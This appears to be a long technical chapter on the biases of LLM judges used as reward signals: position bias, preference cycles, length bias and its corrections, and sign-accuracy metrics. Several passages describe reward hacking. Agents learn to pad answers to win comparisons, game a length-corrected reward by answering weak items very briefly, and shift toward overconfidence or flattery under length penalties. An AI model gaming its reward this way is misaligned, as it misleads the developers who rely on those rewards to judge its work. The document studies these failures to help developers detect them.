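| GPT-4 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 69.4 | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 |

Paired comparison did better on every ordinary set and worse on every adversarial one. The gap on adversarial sets shrank from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 for GPT-4o, so it may be smaller still for current judges.

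Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong verdicts on adversarial pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the flaw in the worse answer but chose that answer anyway. Their remedy, PRePair, has the judge analyse each answer in a separate call and then compare the two with both analyses in the prompt. A group of four answers needs only four analyses, which can be reused across all six comparisons.

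Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report a larger gap in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. When they gave the worse answers irrelevant features that judges favor, about 35% of paired preferences flipped, compared with only 9% of verdicts from separate scores. Swapping the order doesn't prevent this, because a candidate's length and style are the same in either position.

For agents, the adversarial results probably matter more as training goes on, since reinforcement learning strengthens any feature that wins comparisons. With a capable judge, paired comparison is still the better default, because separate scores can tie when attempts are close. Scoring a sample of the winners separately takes little compute and helps check the judge. If attempts keep winning their comparisons while their separate scores stay flat or fall, the judge may be rewarding something superficial.

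### Preference cycles

Paired comparison can also produce a preference cycle, a contradictory set of verdicts in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Position bias alone can cause one. If the three candidates are equally good and the prompts show A before B, B before C and C before A, a judge that always picks the candidate shown first will produce this cycle.

Suppose a judge prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. If these are the three attempts in a GRPO group, each wins once and all get the same reward. In preference training, the cycle would produce three labels that no ranking can satisfy. A gate could accept B over A, C over B and then a near copy of A over C. The log would then contain three improvements, although the agent would be back where it started.

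*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) counted how often a judge's verdicts on three chatbots answering the same instruction formed a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts did so on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were similar. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the rate was 21% to 23% however similar the chatbots were, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give. More recent judges also produced cycles in *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of long answers to questions, at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

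Even when few triples form a cycle, many groups can contain one, because the number of triples grows quickly with group size. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, but between a third and two-thirds of the articles had at least one. Eight candidates make 56 triples and sixteen make 560, so a 4% rate would mean about 22 cycles in a group of sixteen.

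Judging both orders helps if the judge is good enough. *Investigating Non-Transitivity* found 17% to 44% fewer cycles when GPT-4-Turbo judged both orders instead of one chosen at random, though the extra calls may explain some of the reduction. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, judging both orders slightly increased the number of cycles. Letting the judge declare ties strengthened position bias and made cycles more likely. This is a reason to offer the judge only two answers and record a tie when the two orders give different verdicts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced position bias but increased cycles. Some cycles remained even among comparisons whose verdict didn't change with the order, possibly because the judge weighed different qualities in different pairs, such as accuracy in one and clarity in the next.

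A single ranking of the whole group can't contain a cycle, and neither can a set of separate scores. This keeps the rewards consistent with each other but doesn't make the judge more reliable, since it may rank the same candidates differently when they are shown in another order.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures the inconsistency of a set of pairwise verdicts as the smallest number that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For a single three-way cycle, that number is one. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles as a sign of unreliable judgments and filters them out before training. This method assumes that a true ranking exists and that cycles come mostly from random error. When attempts are good in different ways, it may discard valid preferences.

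### A sample protocol

This version compares two candidates in both orders. To randomize the order instead, the code makes only one of the two calls and picks the order independently for each pair.

The prompt has five parts:

1. The task as the agent received it, with every rule that affects quality.
2. The criteria, with an instruction on what matters most if they conflict.
3. The first candidate, under the label A.
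4. The second candidate, under the label B, in the same layout.
5. A request to list the flaws of each candidate separately and then to answer with A or B only.

The labels must not reveal where a candidate came from, so they can't include words such as "parent", "new" or "version 12", timestamps, or file names. Zheng and colleagues' experiment with renamed assistants, described earlier, showed that labels as well as position can affect a judge's verdict. Swapping the two texts while keeping the label A first balances both effects, because each candidate is A in one call and B in the other.

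After each call, the code translates the letter back into a candidate. Suppose the judge answers B both times:

| Call | Shown first, as A | Shown second, as B | Answer | Vote goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | parent | child | B | child |
| 2 | child | parent | B | parent |

For a group, the code shows the candidates in a random order, then maps each position the judge chooses back to the candidate shown there. Without this mapping, the verdicts carry no information about the candidates. The raw answers can look unanimous even when the votes are split, because the same position can hold different candidates in different prompts.

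For every call, the log should include the identifiers of both candidates, which one came first, the raw answer, the translated vote, any scores or probabilities, and the versions of the judge and prompt. Failed calls should be logged too. The code should retry a failed call with the candidates in the same order, because drawing a new order would unbalance the design if one order fails more often than the other.

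Reusing cached computations can also change a judge's choice, especially when the candidates are shuffled. *When KV Cache Reuse Fails in Multi-Agent Systems* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a shortcut that reuses a model's stored computations for each candidate instead of processing the whole prompt afresh. On school maths problems with four candidates, a small Llama judge chose the same candidate with and without the shortcut 51% of the time when the order was fixed, but only 20% of the time when it was shuffled. The judge has to process the candidates together to compare them properly.

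Logging the displayed order lets a developer estimate b later. In their OSCAR study, Liu and colleagues warn against the common practice of always storing the preferred answer in the first column, because this erases the record of which answer was shown first. A developer who has that record can fit d and b together. This gives better estimates than fitting one quality score per candidate to order-averaged verdicts, because averaging shrinks small gaps more than large ones. With b = 3, averaging keeps about 18% of a log-odds gap of 0.4 but 46% of a gap of 4.

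Estimating the position bias b doesn't always require showing a pair in both orders. If the judge compares A with B, B with C and C with A, and the first-named candidate is in the favoured slot each time, the three log-odds add up to 3b because the differences in quality cancel around the loop. Cai and colleagues prove that estimating b requires at least one loop in the log where the order effects don't cancel, and that a pair shown in both orders is the shortest such loop. A gate that always shows the parent first and never compares distant versions produces no loops, so its log can't show whether the judge favours the parent or the first slot.

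## Measuring and correcting length bias

A judge may be right to prefer a longer answer. For example, an itinerary that names a fallback train may be more useful than one that doesn't. To distinguish length bias from a justified preference, a developer has to hold quality fixed or know which candidate is better. Position bias is simpler to test because a candidate's position never affects its quality.

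### Three tests

In a padding test, the developer lengthens an answer without adding content and has the judge compare the two versions. The correct verdict is a tie. The padding score is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the longer version minus the share on which it picks the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and an unbiased judge scores about 0.

A cutting test removes part of a complete answer, so the longer version is better and the judge should prefer it. The test detects judges that mark answers down for being complete. After a correction for length bias, it can also check that the judge still rewards content. It can't detect a bias towards length, because a judge that only counted words would pass perfectly.

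The third test uses real pairs with gold labels to compare how often the judge picks the longer candidate with how often the longer candidate is correct. With ties excluded, the first rate minus the second equals the share of pairs on which the judge wrongly picks the longer candidate minus the share on which it wrongly picks the shorter one.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, made this comparison with GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar. On the benchmark's ordinary pairs, the judge chose the longer answer 55% of the time, and the longer answer was the gold choice 56% of the time. On Neighbor, an adversarial subset, the judge chose the longer answer 40% of the time, but it was the gold choice only 13% of the time. The judge showed a clear length bias only on Neighbor, even though it chose the longer answer less often there. The rate at which a judge chooses longer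 answers is therefore a poor measure of length bias unless it is compared with the gold rate.

The measured length bias depends on the kind of padding. Xu and colleagues found that judges penalised obvious filler. When the padding was authoritative-sounding clauses with no content, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in every pair of equal quality. A test with crude filler could miss the bias or get its direction wrong. If the judge reads whole trajectories, the developer should pad those too, for example with repeated searches that return nothing new.

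### How large the bias is and which way it points

The 2026 paper *Judging the Judges* ran the first two tests on five judges in spring 2025. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded 50 answers. The longer versions averaged 178 words and the shorter ones 64. In 16 pairs the "expanded" version was shorter than the original, so the paper scored each pair by actual length. The cutting test shortened 25 answers from an average of 485 words to 182. The table shows padding scores for three prompts and, for the plain prompt, how often each judge picked the complete answer.

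| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning and criteria, both orders | Picks the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

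With the plain prompt, three judges favoured padded answers, one was close to neutral and one favoured shorter answers. With only 50 pairs, chance can move a score by as much as 0.28 in either direction, so only the two largest of these scores are clearly different from zero. Even so, a developer can't assume that a judge favours length, and a fixed length penalty would push a judge like Claude Sonnet 4 further from neutral.

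*Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a much smaller length bias, below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, but warns against generalising from its single prompt and single measure of length. GPT-4o-mini had the largest value, 0.010, yet it always preferred the elaborated answers of Xu and colleagues, so a judge can show almost no length bias on ordinary chatbot answers and still be easily swayed by the right kind of extra text.

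Cheaper judges seem more vulnerable to length bias. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen judges and estimated the change in an answer's log-odds of winning from elaboration that adds no content. The estimate was +1.78 for Llama 3.1 8B and +0.98 for GPT-4o-mini, but only +0.14 for GPT-5.1 and +0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it was −0.50. The estimates for the strongest judges rest on one to three sets of answers each, and all the estimates depend on an assumption discussed below.

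### Why swapping the order doesn't help

The log-odds model from the previous sections needs one more term to describe length bias:

log-odds of picking the longer candidate = d + ℓ ± b

Here d is the difference in quality, positive if the longer candidate is better, and ℓ is the bonus the judge gives for length. Unlike the position term b, ℓ keeps its sign when the candidates swap places.

Suppose the longer candidate is slightly worse, with d = −0.3, but the judge gives it a length bonus of ℓ = +0.5. Without position bias, the log-odds of the judge picking it are +0.2 in both orders, so it wins 55% of the time. With a position bias of b = 1, it wins 77% of the time in the favoured slot and 31% in the other. Averaging over the two orders gives 54%, so the judge still favours the worse candidate.

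As with a fixed order, extra calls only make the majority more likely to be wrong. Without position bias, the majority of 101 independent calls has an 84% chance of favouring the worse candidate. The table above shows the same limit in practice. With the last of the three prompts, the judges compared every pair in both orders, and four of the five still had a higher padding score than with the plain prompt.

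Unlike position, which the developer's code sets, length is under the agent's control, so training can exploit the bonus for longer answers. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average answer length on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version that scaled down rewards for longer answers ended at 1,178 tokens with comparable or better scores, so most of the extra text wasn't needed.

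### Instructions and matched lengths

The easiest correction is to change the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice, which is either to tell the judge to penalise unnecessary length or to cut all answers to a fixed length before judging. Cutting is risky for agents because their result often comes at the end. It can also make a complete answer look unfinished, and judges marked such answers down in the cutting test.

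Evidence that better prompting reduces length bias is weak. In *Judging the Judges*, no prompting strategy reduced it in every model. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from near neutral to a clear preference for padded answers. Adding criteria may have contributed to the high scores in the next column, because one criterion was completeness, which padded text can appear to satisfy. These prompts asked for more analysis but didn't tell the judge to disregard length, so they don't directly test that common advice. Adding such an instruction takes little effort, but the developer should repeat the padding test with the new prompt before relying on it.

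Matching the lengths of two answers prevents a judge from favoring one because it is longer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates an answer's appeal into desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the answer and does depend on length. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this analysis led to AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length.

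The answers' lengths may not need to match exactly. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, found that length began to mislead a small judge based on Llama 3 8B once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one. That threshold comes from a single judge, so it is only a starting point for a developer's own test. For developers who train their own judge, the paper found that adding 8,504 training pairs in which the bad answer had an attractive style but a serious error improved the judge in every category of three benchmarks.

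Matching pairs by length suits preference training, where a developer can choose from many pairs. It suits GRPO less well, because a group contains only the attempts the agent happened to make. Skipping pairs of unequal length would also discard the comparisons that show whether extra text was worth writing.

### Length penalties

A length penalty subtracts something from the reward for every token:

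reward = judge's score − λ × length

The length penalty λ is hard to choose when the scores are close together. Suppose a judge scores four attempts 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, and they are 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 tokens long. A penalty of 0.01 per 100 tokens gives all four a reward of 0.76, so the group provides no training signal. A penalty of 0.02 reverses the ranking, and GRPO then reinforces the two attempts that the judge scored lowest.

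Tasks with a correctness check have a safer option. A method described in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) gives wrong answers nothing and each correct answer

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / std)

The mean and standard deviation of length come from correct answers to the same prompt, so hard problems can have longer answers without an excessive penalty. As long as α is at most 1, a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. Open-ended tasks don't have this clear division between correct and wrong answers.

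Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often a length adjustment reverses the sign of an advantage. They applied the scaling rule from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* to stored groups of attempts. With an LLM judge's graded scores, 11.5% of the advantages changed sign. When they reduced the same scores to pass or fail, only 0.7% did. Across three sources of reward, the averages were 11.7% for graded scores and 0.3% for pass or fail.

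Their alternative first computes the advantages from the quality scores alone. It then adds a bonus to each attempt that has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average length of such attempts. The bonus is larger when the attempts with positive advantages have similar scores. In the example above, the third and fourth attempts have positive advantages and average 900 tokens. Only the third, at 800 tokens, receives a bonus, and no advantage changes sign.

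In tests on two models, the method made answers about 30% shorter than training on quality alone did. It kept 98% to 102% of the improvement in benchmark scores, whereas two methods that build length into the reward kept 68% to 76%. When an LLM judge supplied the reward, the method made answers 29% shorter and kept 99% of the improvement.

Weng and colleagues also tested whether the reversals themselves did harm. When they set each reversed advantage to zero during training, the scaling rule kept about 87% of the improvement instead of about 76%, with answers of about the same length. Many of the reversals in that setting were mistakes.

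A reversal is a mistake only if the judge had the direction right. The method treats the judge's score as quality, so it keeps any length bias in that score. If padding has lifted a poor attempt above its group's average, the method keeps the attempt's advantage positive, and the brevity bonus can only favour other attempts slightly more. The method is therefore a good way to save tokens when the judge has passed a padding test, but it can't correct the length bias of a judge that has failed.

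### Regression on length

Regression estimates how much length contributes to the judge's verdicts and removes that part. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced the best-known version. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Their regression has three terms:

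log-odds that the model wins = model + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction

The first term represents the model's overall quality, and the last represents how hard each instruction is. The tanh function flattens out, so an enormous difference in length has little more effect than a large one. Dubois and colleagues fit the regression to the judge's verdicts, then set the length term to zero to estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

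In a test of the correction, GPT-4 was instructed to be either concise or detailed. Its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correlation between the model ranking and one based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain an improvement of that size (p = 0.07).

A model can also game the correction. When Dubois and colleagues cut a model's weak answers to a few characters, the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Constraining the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%. An agent trained against a length-corrected reward could learn to exploit the same flaw by answering very briefly whenever its answer is likely to be weak.

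*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that regression also requires every model to produce some long and some short answers, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check this. The problem is acute at a gate. If a child's outputs are always longer than its parent's, regression can't separate the judge's preference for the child from its preference for length. One remedy is to prompt both versions for shorter and longer outputs.

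### When length and quality can be told apart

Even with plenty of variation, comparisons alone can't separate the effect of length from quality if every answer has its own unknown quality. In the earlier example, the judge picks the longer candidate 55% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of +0.2. A quality difference of −0.3 with a length bonus of +0.5 would predict the same verdicts as a quality difference of +0.2 with no bonus.

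Xu and colleagues prove that no number of comparisons can separate a judge's length bonus from the quality of long answers. Adding a constant to the quality of every long answer and subtracting it from the length bonus leaves all predicted verdicts unchanged. They confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons gave no more information about the bonus. Any split between length bonus and quality that a program reports must therefore come from an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated.

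AlpacaEval's regression gives each model one quality term for all its answers, adjusted only for the difficulty of the instruction, and treats the remaining link between length and winning as bias. If a model writes more on the instructions where it has more useful information to give, the correction removes credit for real quality.

Whether a length correction helps depends on whether length is unrelated to quality, as the correction assumes. Xu and colleagues made this true by design: they built sets of 30 factual answers from true and false statements and padded some answers with elaboration that added no content. They then measured the share of the five best answers that the judge ranked in its top five. Averaged over five biased judges, this share was 0.61 both for a simple count of wins and after a majority vote over both answer orders. Regressing out length raised it to 0.85.

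Those sets were ideal for regression, and real data can be less favourable. On a set of news summaries where people tended to rate longer ones higher, a closely related correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 0.52 to 0.43. In simulations, the correction began to do harm once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. Agent data could fall on either side of that threshold, because a longer trajectory may mean that the agent was more thorough or that it got lost.

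A correction can also hurt when there is little bias to remove. In the same factual sets, it lowered the result for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.93 to 0.87 and did not change the results for most of the strongest judges. A developer whose judge does well on the padding and gold-label tests should probably use its scores uncorrected.

Xu and colleagues offer two ways to avoid relying on the assumption. One is to show the judge the same content in a short and a long version. The quality terms then cancel, leaving only the length bonus and the position term, and running this padding test in both orders separates the two. If a judge has a padding score of +0.40 and never declares a tie, it picks the longer version 70% of the time, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.85. That is almost three times what is needed to outweigh a true difference of −0.3. The estimate applies only to the kind and amount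 of padding tested, so the test material should resemble what the agent writes.

The other way is to use a few gold labels to decide whether to correct at all, applying the correction only if the corrected verdicts agree with the labels at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With 10 labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials, but the trials reused 60 sets of answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 6%. Where length was irrelevant to quality, the rule applied the correction in only 34% of cases with 10 labels and 59% with 40.

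Developers can also use gold labels to fit a correction. Xu and colleagues did this for length and formatting on LLMBar, and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the gold labels rose from 58% to 86% on the Neighbor subset and barely changed on ordinary pairs. This is the most direct approach for a developer who already has gold labels from the agent's own task.

### When one bias replaces another

Most evidence on what happens after a correction comes from reward models rather than LLM judges. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, it compared an incorrect answer with a correct one, in a normal version averaging 171 words and a wordy version averaging 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both cases.

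None of the five passed. An older model did no better than chance on the normal versions, but often chose the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A developer who corrects a judge should therefore rerun both the padding and cutting tests, because checking only whether the judge still favours long answers would miss a new bias toward short ones.

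Fein and colleagues corrected the models by removing the direction in each model's activations that separated wordy correct answers from concise ones. For the older model, the correlation between reward and length on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy across the five models fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method requires access to a model's activations, so it can't be used on judges available only through an API.

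A correction can shorten answers and still make the agent worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model using GRPO, a reward model and a length penalty of varying strength. The table compares runs with no penalty to runs with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
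| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tracked only length and a multiple-choice benchmark would have called the penalty a success. When the model was trained without the penalty, its confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so training alone didn't cause the changes.

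Lamparth and colleagues explain the result as bias substitution, in which optimisation moves from the penalised feature to another that the reward model also favours. Reward models already score expressions of doubt lower. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the accuracy of reward models dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. Expressing doubt also takes extra tokens, so a length penalty further pushes the trained model to leave it out. However, part of the trained model's fall in accuracy may come from brevity, since writing less leaves it less room to work out an answer.

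A length penalty could favour flattery as well as confidence. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to people whom other readers had judged to be at fault, and the responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, flattery did not increase significantly in the training experiment.

Testing a correction on a fixed set of answers can't rule out substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a substitution and an overcorrection can produce identical scores on such a set, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends on the answers the trained model writes, which aren't in the set. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

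When Lamparth and colleagues pooled answers to all prompts, one published correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a developer using it should measure and correct length bias within those groups.

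Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward before a full training run, either with a short run or by using the reward to select the best of many answers. The developer can then compare true quality, length, confidence and flattery with and without the correction. They suggest repeating this with at least two starting models, because the same correction can succeed with one and fail with another.

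## Calculating sign consistency and sign accuracy

Sign consistency measures how often a judge keeps the same preference after an irrelevant change, and sign accuracy measures how often its preference is correct. Both are averages over pairs, but sign accuracy on the same data can be 45% or 85% depending on how the developer counts ties.

### The two formulas

For each pair, call one candidate A and the other B, and keep those names when the two change places in the prompt. Let m be the judge margin of A over B, m′ the margin for the same pair after an irrelevant change, and g the true gain of A over B. The sign function is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Over N pairs,

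sign consistency = (number of pairs with sign(m) = sign(m′)) / N

sign accuracy = (number of pairs with sign(m) = sign(g)) / N

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the second formula to define a reward model's accuracy. The researchers warn that accuracy on a benchmark can be misleading, because training applies the reward only to outputs that the model being trained produces on its training prompts. A developer should draw the pairs from those outputs and calculate m the same way training does, either by averaging the two orders or by making one call in random order.

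Sign consistency also depends on which irrelevant change the developer makes. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, had judges score 60 group travel plans at temperature 0, both as exact repeats and in 55 reworded or rearranged versions with the same content. Gemini 3 Flash gave the same score on every exact repeat, but across versions of the same plan, the variance of its scores reached 1.72 in one set of plans, a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. A sign consistency figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which change was tested.

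### The same measures under other names

Neither name is standard. The table converts the common alternatives.

| Name elsewhere | Equivalent |
|---|---|
| Position consistency | Sign consistency when only the order changes |
| Flip rate, swap error, inconsistency rate | 1 − sign consistency |
| Pairwise accuracy, ranking accuracy, sign match, direction agreement | Sign accuracy |
| Concordance, area under the curve (AUC) | Sign accuracy with ties counted as half |
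| Sign error, pairwise error | 1 − sign accuracy |

The conversions are approximate because papers that use the same name for a measure may treat ties differently. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) checks whether AI reviewers write more comments on weaker papers. It counts ties as half in its pairwise accuracy, which makes that measure identical to the AUC. A value below 0.5 means the reviewer writes more comments on the stronger paper more often than on the weaker one. *ExAtlas* (2026) uses "sign match" for the share of social science experiments in which the predicted effect has the same direction as the reported one.

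Other fields also use these exact names. In *LLM-Guided Retrieval for Prediction of Molecular Perturbation Responses* (2026), sign accuracy is the share of genes whose predicted change in activity has the same sign as the true change. In *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*, Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) use both names for estimated advantages in GRPO, but their "sign consistency" means agreement with the true advantages, so it is a kind of accuracy. In one simulation, they count an estimate as correct only if all eight signs in a group are right. This is much stricter than scoring each sign separately, since eight independent signs that are each right 90% of the time are all right only 43% of the time.

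### Ties, weights and the unit of comparison

As written, the accuracy formula counts a judge's tie as an error whenever the gold label is not a tie. A developer can instead drop the judge's ties and calculate accuracy only on the pairs where the judge picked a winner. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) drops ties from its sign test because they don't indicate a direction. A sign test checks whether gains outnumber losses by more than chance would explain.

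Counting a tie as half gives the judge the score it could expect if a coin toss broke its ties. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), a study of what predicts a neural network's performance on new data, has a compact formula for the error. Rewritten as accuracy, it is

accuracy on one pair = ½ × [1 + sign(m) × sign(g)]

This is 1 when the signs match, 0 when they are opposite and ½ when either is zero.

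The best way to score ties depends on what a tie does in the developer's system. A gate has to accept or reject, so a tie should count as the decision the gate would make. For a reward, half credit is reasonable. Dropping ties inflates the score of a judge that declares them on hard pairs, so a result calculated that way should be reported with the tie rate.

When the gold label is a tie, neither direction is correct. The literal formula gives a judge credit for also calling a tie, while the half-credit formula gives ½ whatever the judge does. Teng and colleagues found near-perfect sign accuracy in groups where all eight attempts succeeded or all eight failed, but those groups had no differences to detect. It is usually clearer to leave out pairs with tied gold labels and report separately how often the judge picks a winner on them.

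Ties account for much of the apparent disagreement between LLM judges and people in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compared their preferences on 150 pairs of AI-generated research ideas. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the human verdict exactly in 63.7% of comparisons and contradicted it in 10.0%. In the other 26.3%, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Two human annotators matched each other exactly in only 44.0% of comparisons, and also contradicted each other in 10.0%.

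Sign consistency needs a tie rule as well. Both *LLMAdBench* and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* require the verdict to reverse when the two responses are swapped, so a tie followed by a win is inconsistent. Under this rule, the second paper found inconsistency rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

*mimeo* (2026), a test of agent skills compiled from experts' public work, warns against comparing such figures with 50% when the judge can declare ties. Suppose a judge answers at random, picking each slot 40% of the time and declaring a tie 20% of the time. Its two verdicts will agree on 36% of pairs. If it instead picks each slot 5% of the time and declares a tie 90% of the time, they will agree on 81.5% of pairs, even though its verdicts still don't depend on the candidates.

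**Weights.** Counting every pair equally gives small and large mistakes the same weight. A developer can instead weight each pair by the size of its true gain. Suppose a judge is right on eight pairs with a gain of 0.1 each and wrong on two with a gain of 1 each. Its sign accuracy is 80% with equal weights but 0.8/2.8, or 29%, when weighted by gain.

Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² for weights w, is 3.8 in this example, so the ten pairs give an estimate about as precise as four equally weighted pairs would. In the 2020 study, a result counts only if its effective sample size is at least 12.

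Weighting verdicts by how strongly the judge prefers one answer can change which agent wins. According to *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), Arena-Hard gives a strong preference three times the weight of a slight one. An agent that wins six comparisons slightly and loses three strongly leads six to three without weights but trails six to nine with them.

Breaking results down by margin avoids having to choose weights. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, used three judges to compare the difficulty of pairs of questions. Swapping the order changed 7% of their combined verdicts overall, but 28% of those with the smallest margin, 11% of those in the middle and 2% of those with the largest. The overall figure would greatly understate how often verdicts change in a training run made up mostly of close pairs.

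**Single outputs or whole agents.** A gate or leaderboard compares whole agents, so the relevant sign is that of the mean margin over many tasks. *ReFigBench* (2026) tested agents that rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, using either a specialised workflow or direct instructions. GPT-5.4 judged all the results three times. For four agent set-ups, the difference between the two approaches kept its sign in every run. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, for example, it was +3.16, +3.32 and +3.61. For a fifth set-up, the difference was indistinguishable from zero each time. The sign for whole agents can be this stable even when many single verdicts are not, so a developer should state whether a reported consistency or accuracy applies to single outputs or whole agents.

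### Why a consistent judge can be wrong

A judge that always picks the longer answer is 100% consistent. If the longer answer is better in 110 of 200 pairs, the judge's sign accuracy is 55%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 62%, so the test can't distinguish it from a coin toss. On the adversarial pairs from the previous section, the same judge would be right only 13% of the time.

Inconsistency, on the other hand, does limit accuracy. If a judge never declares a tie and its verdict changes with the order, exactly one of its two verdicts is right. With consistency c, and accuracy a on the consistent pairs,

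accuracy over both orders = c × a + (1 − c)/2

The judge in the worked swap test was consistent on 60% of pairs, so its accuracy must be between 20% and 80%. If it is right on 75% of the consistent pairs, its accuracy is 65%.

Disagreement between judges also limits how accurate they can be on average. In *CodeHOI* (2026), four current judges compared 120 pairs of animations of hands and objects. Reversing the order changed 11.7% to 20.0% of their preferences. Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with each of the other three on 67.5% to 70.0% of pairs. Two judges that disagree can't both be right, so if they disagree on 30% of pairs, their average accuracy is at most 85%.

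Agreement between two judges doesn't guarantee that they are right, because judges with the same length bias can agree and both be wrong. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) found that two judges agreed on the direction of 74.6% of pairs when they scored candidates separately and 87.7% when they compared them in both orders. The paper calls this a consistency check and treats calibration against human rankings as a separate matter.

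Removing a bias may improve consistency without improving accuracy. In the study of score options described earlier, Xu and colleagues averaged over balanced orders, which cancels the effect of order by design. This detectably improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 tests compared with one fixed order, and the other four tests were inconclusive.

### Where the true gain comes from

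Task checks are the easiest source of gold labels, but they measure only what their rules cover. In Yu's lunar lander test, the judges' rankings were essentially perfect when one of the two landers crashed. When one came to rest and the other ran out of time, the rankings agreed with the simulator's reward only 62% to 66% of the time, largely because of the landing-bonus rule described in the first section.

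Human experts can assess qualities that no program checks, but they make mistakes and disagree. If a gold label is wrong with probability e, independently of the judge's errors, and nobody declares ties, then

measured accuracy = a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e

Here a is the judge's true accuracy over all pairs, and e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. With 10% wrong labels, a judge that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 74% of the time, and a perfect judge appears to be right 90% of the time. A developer who knows e can calculate a as (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e).

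Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, estimated this effect for whole systems, such as translation programs. They found that a predictor that always identified the truly better system would still disagree with the human labels on about 5% of pairs.

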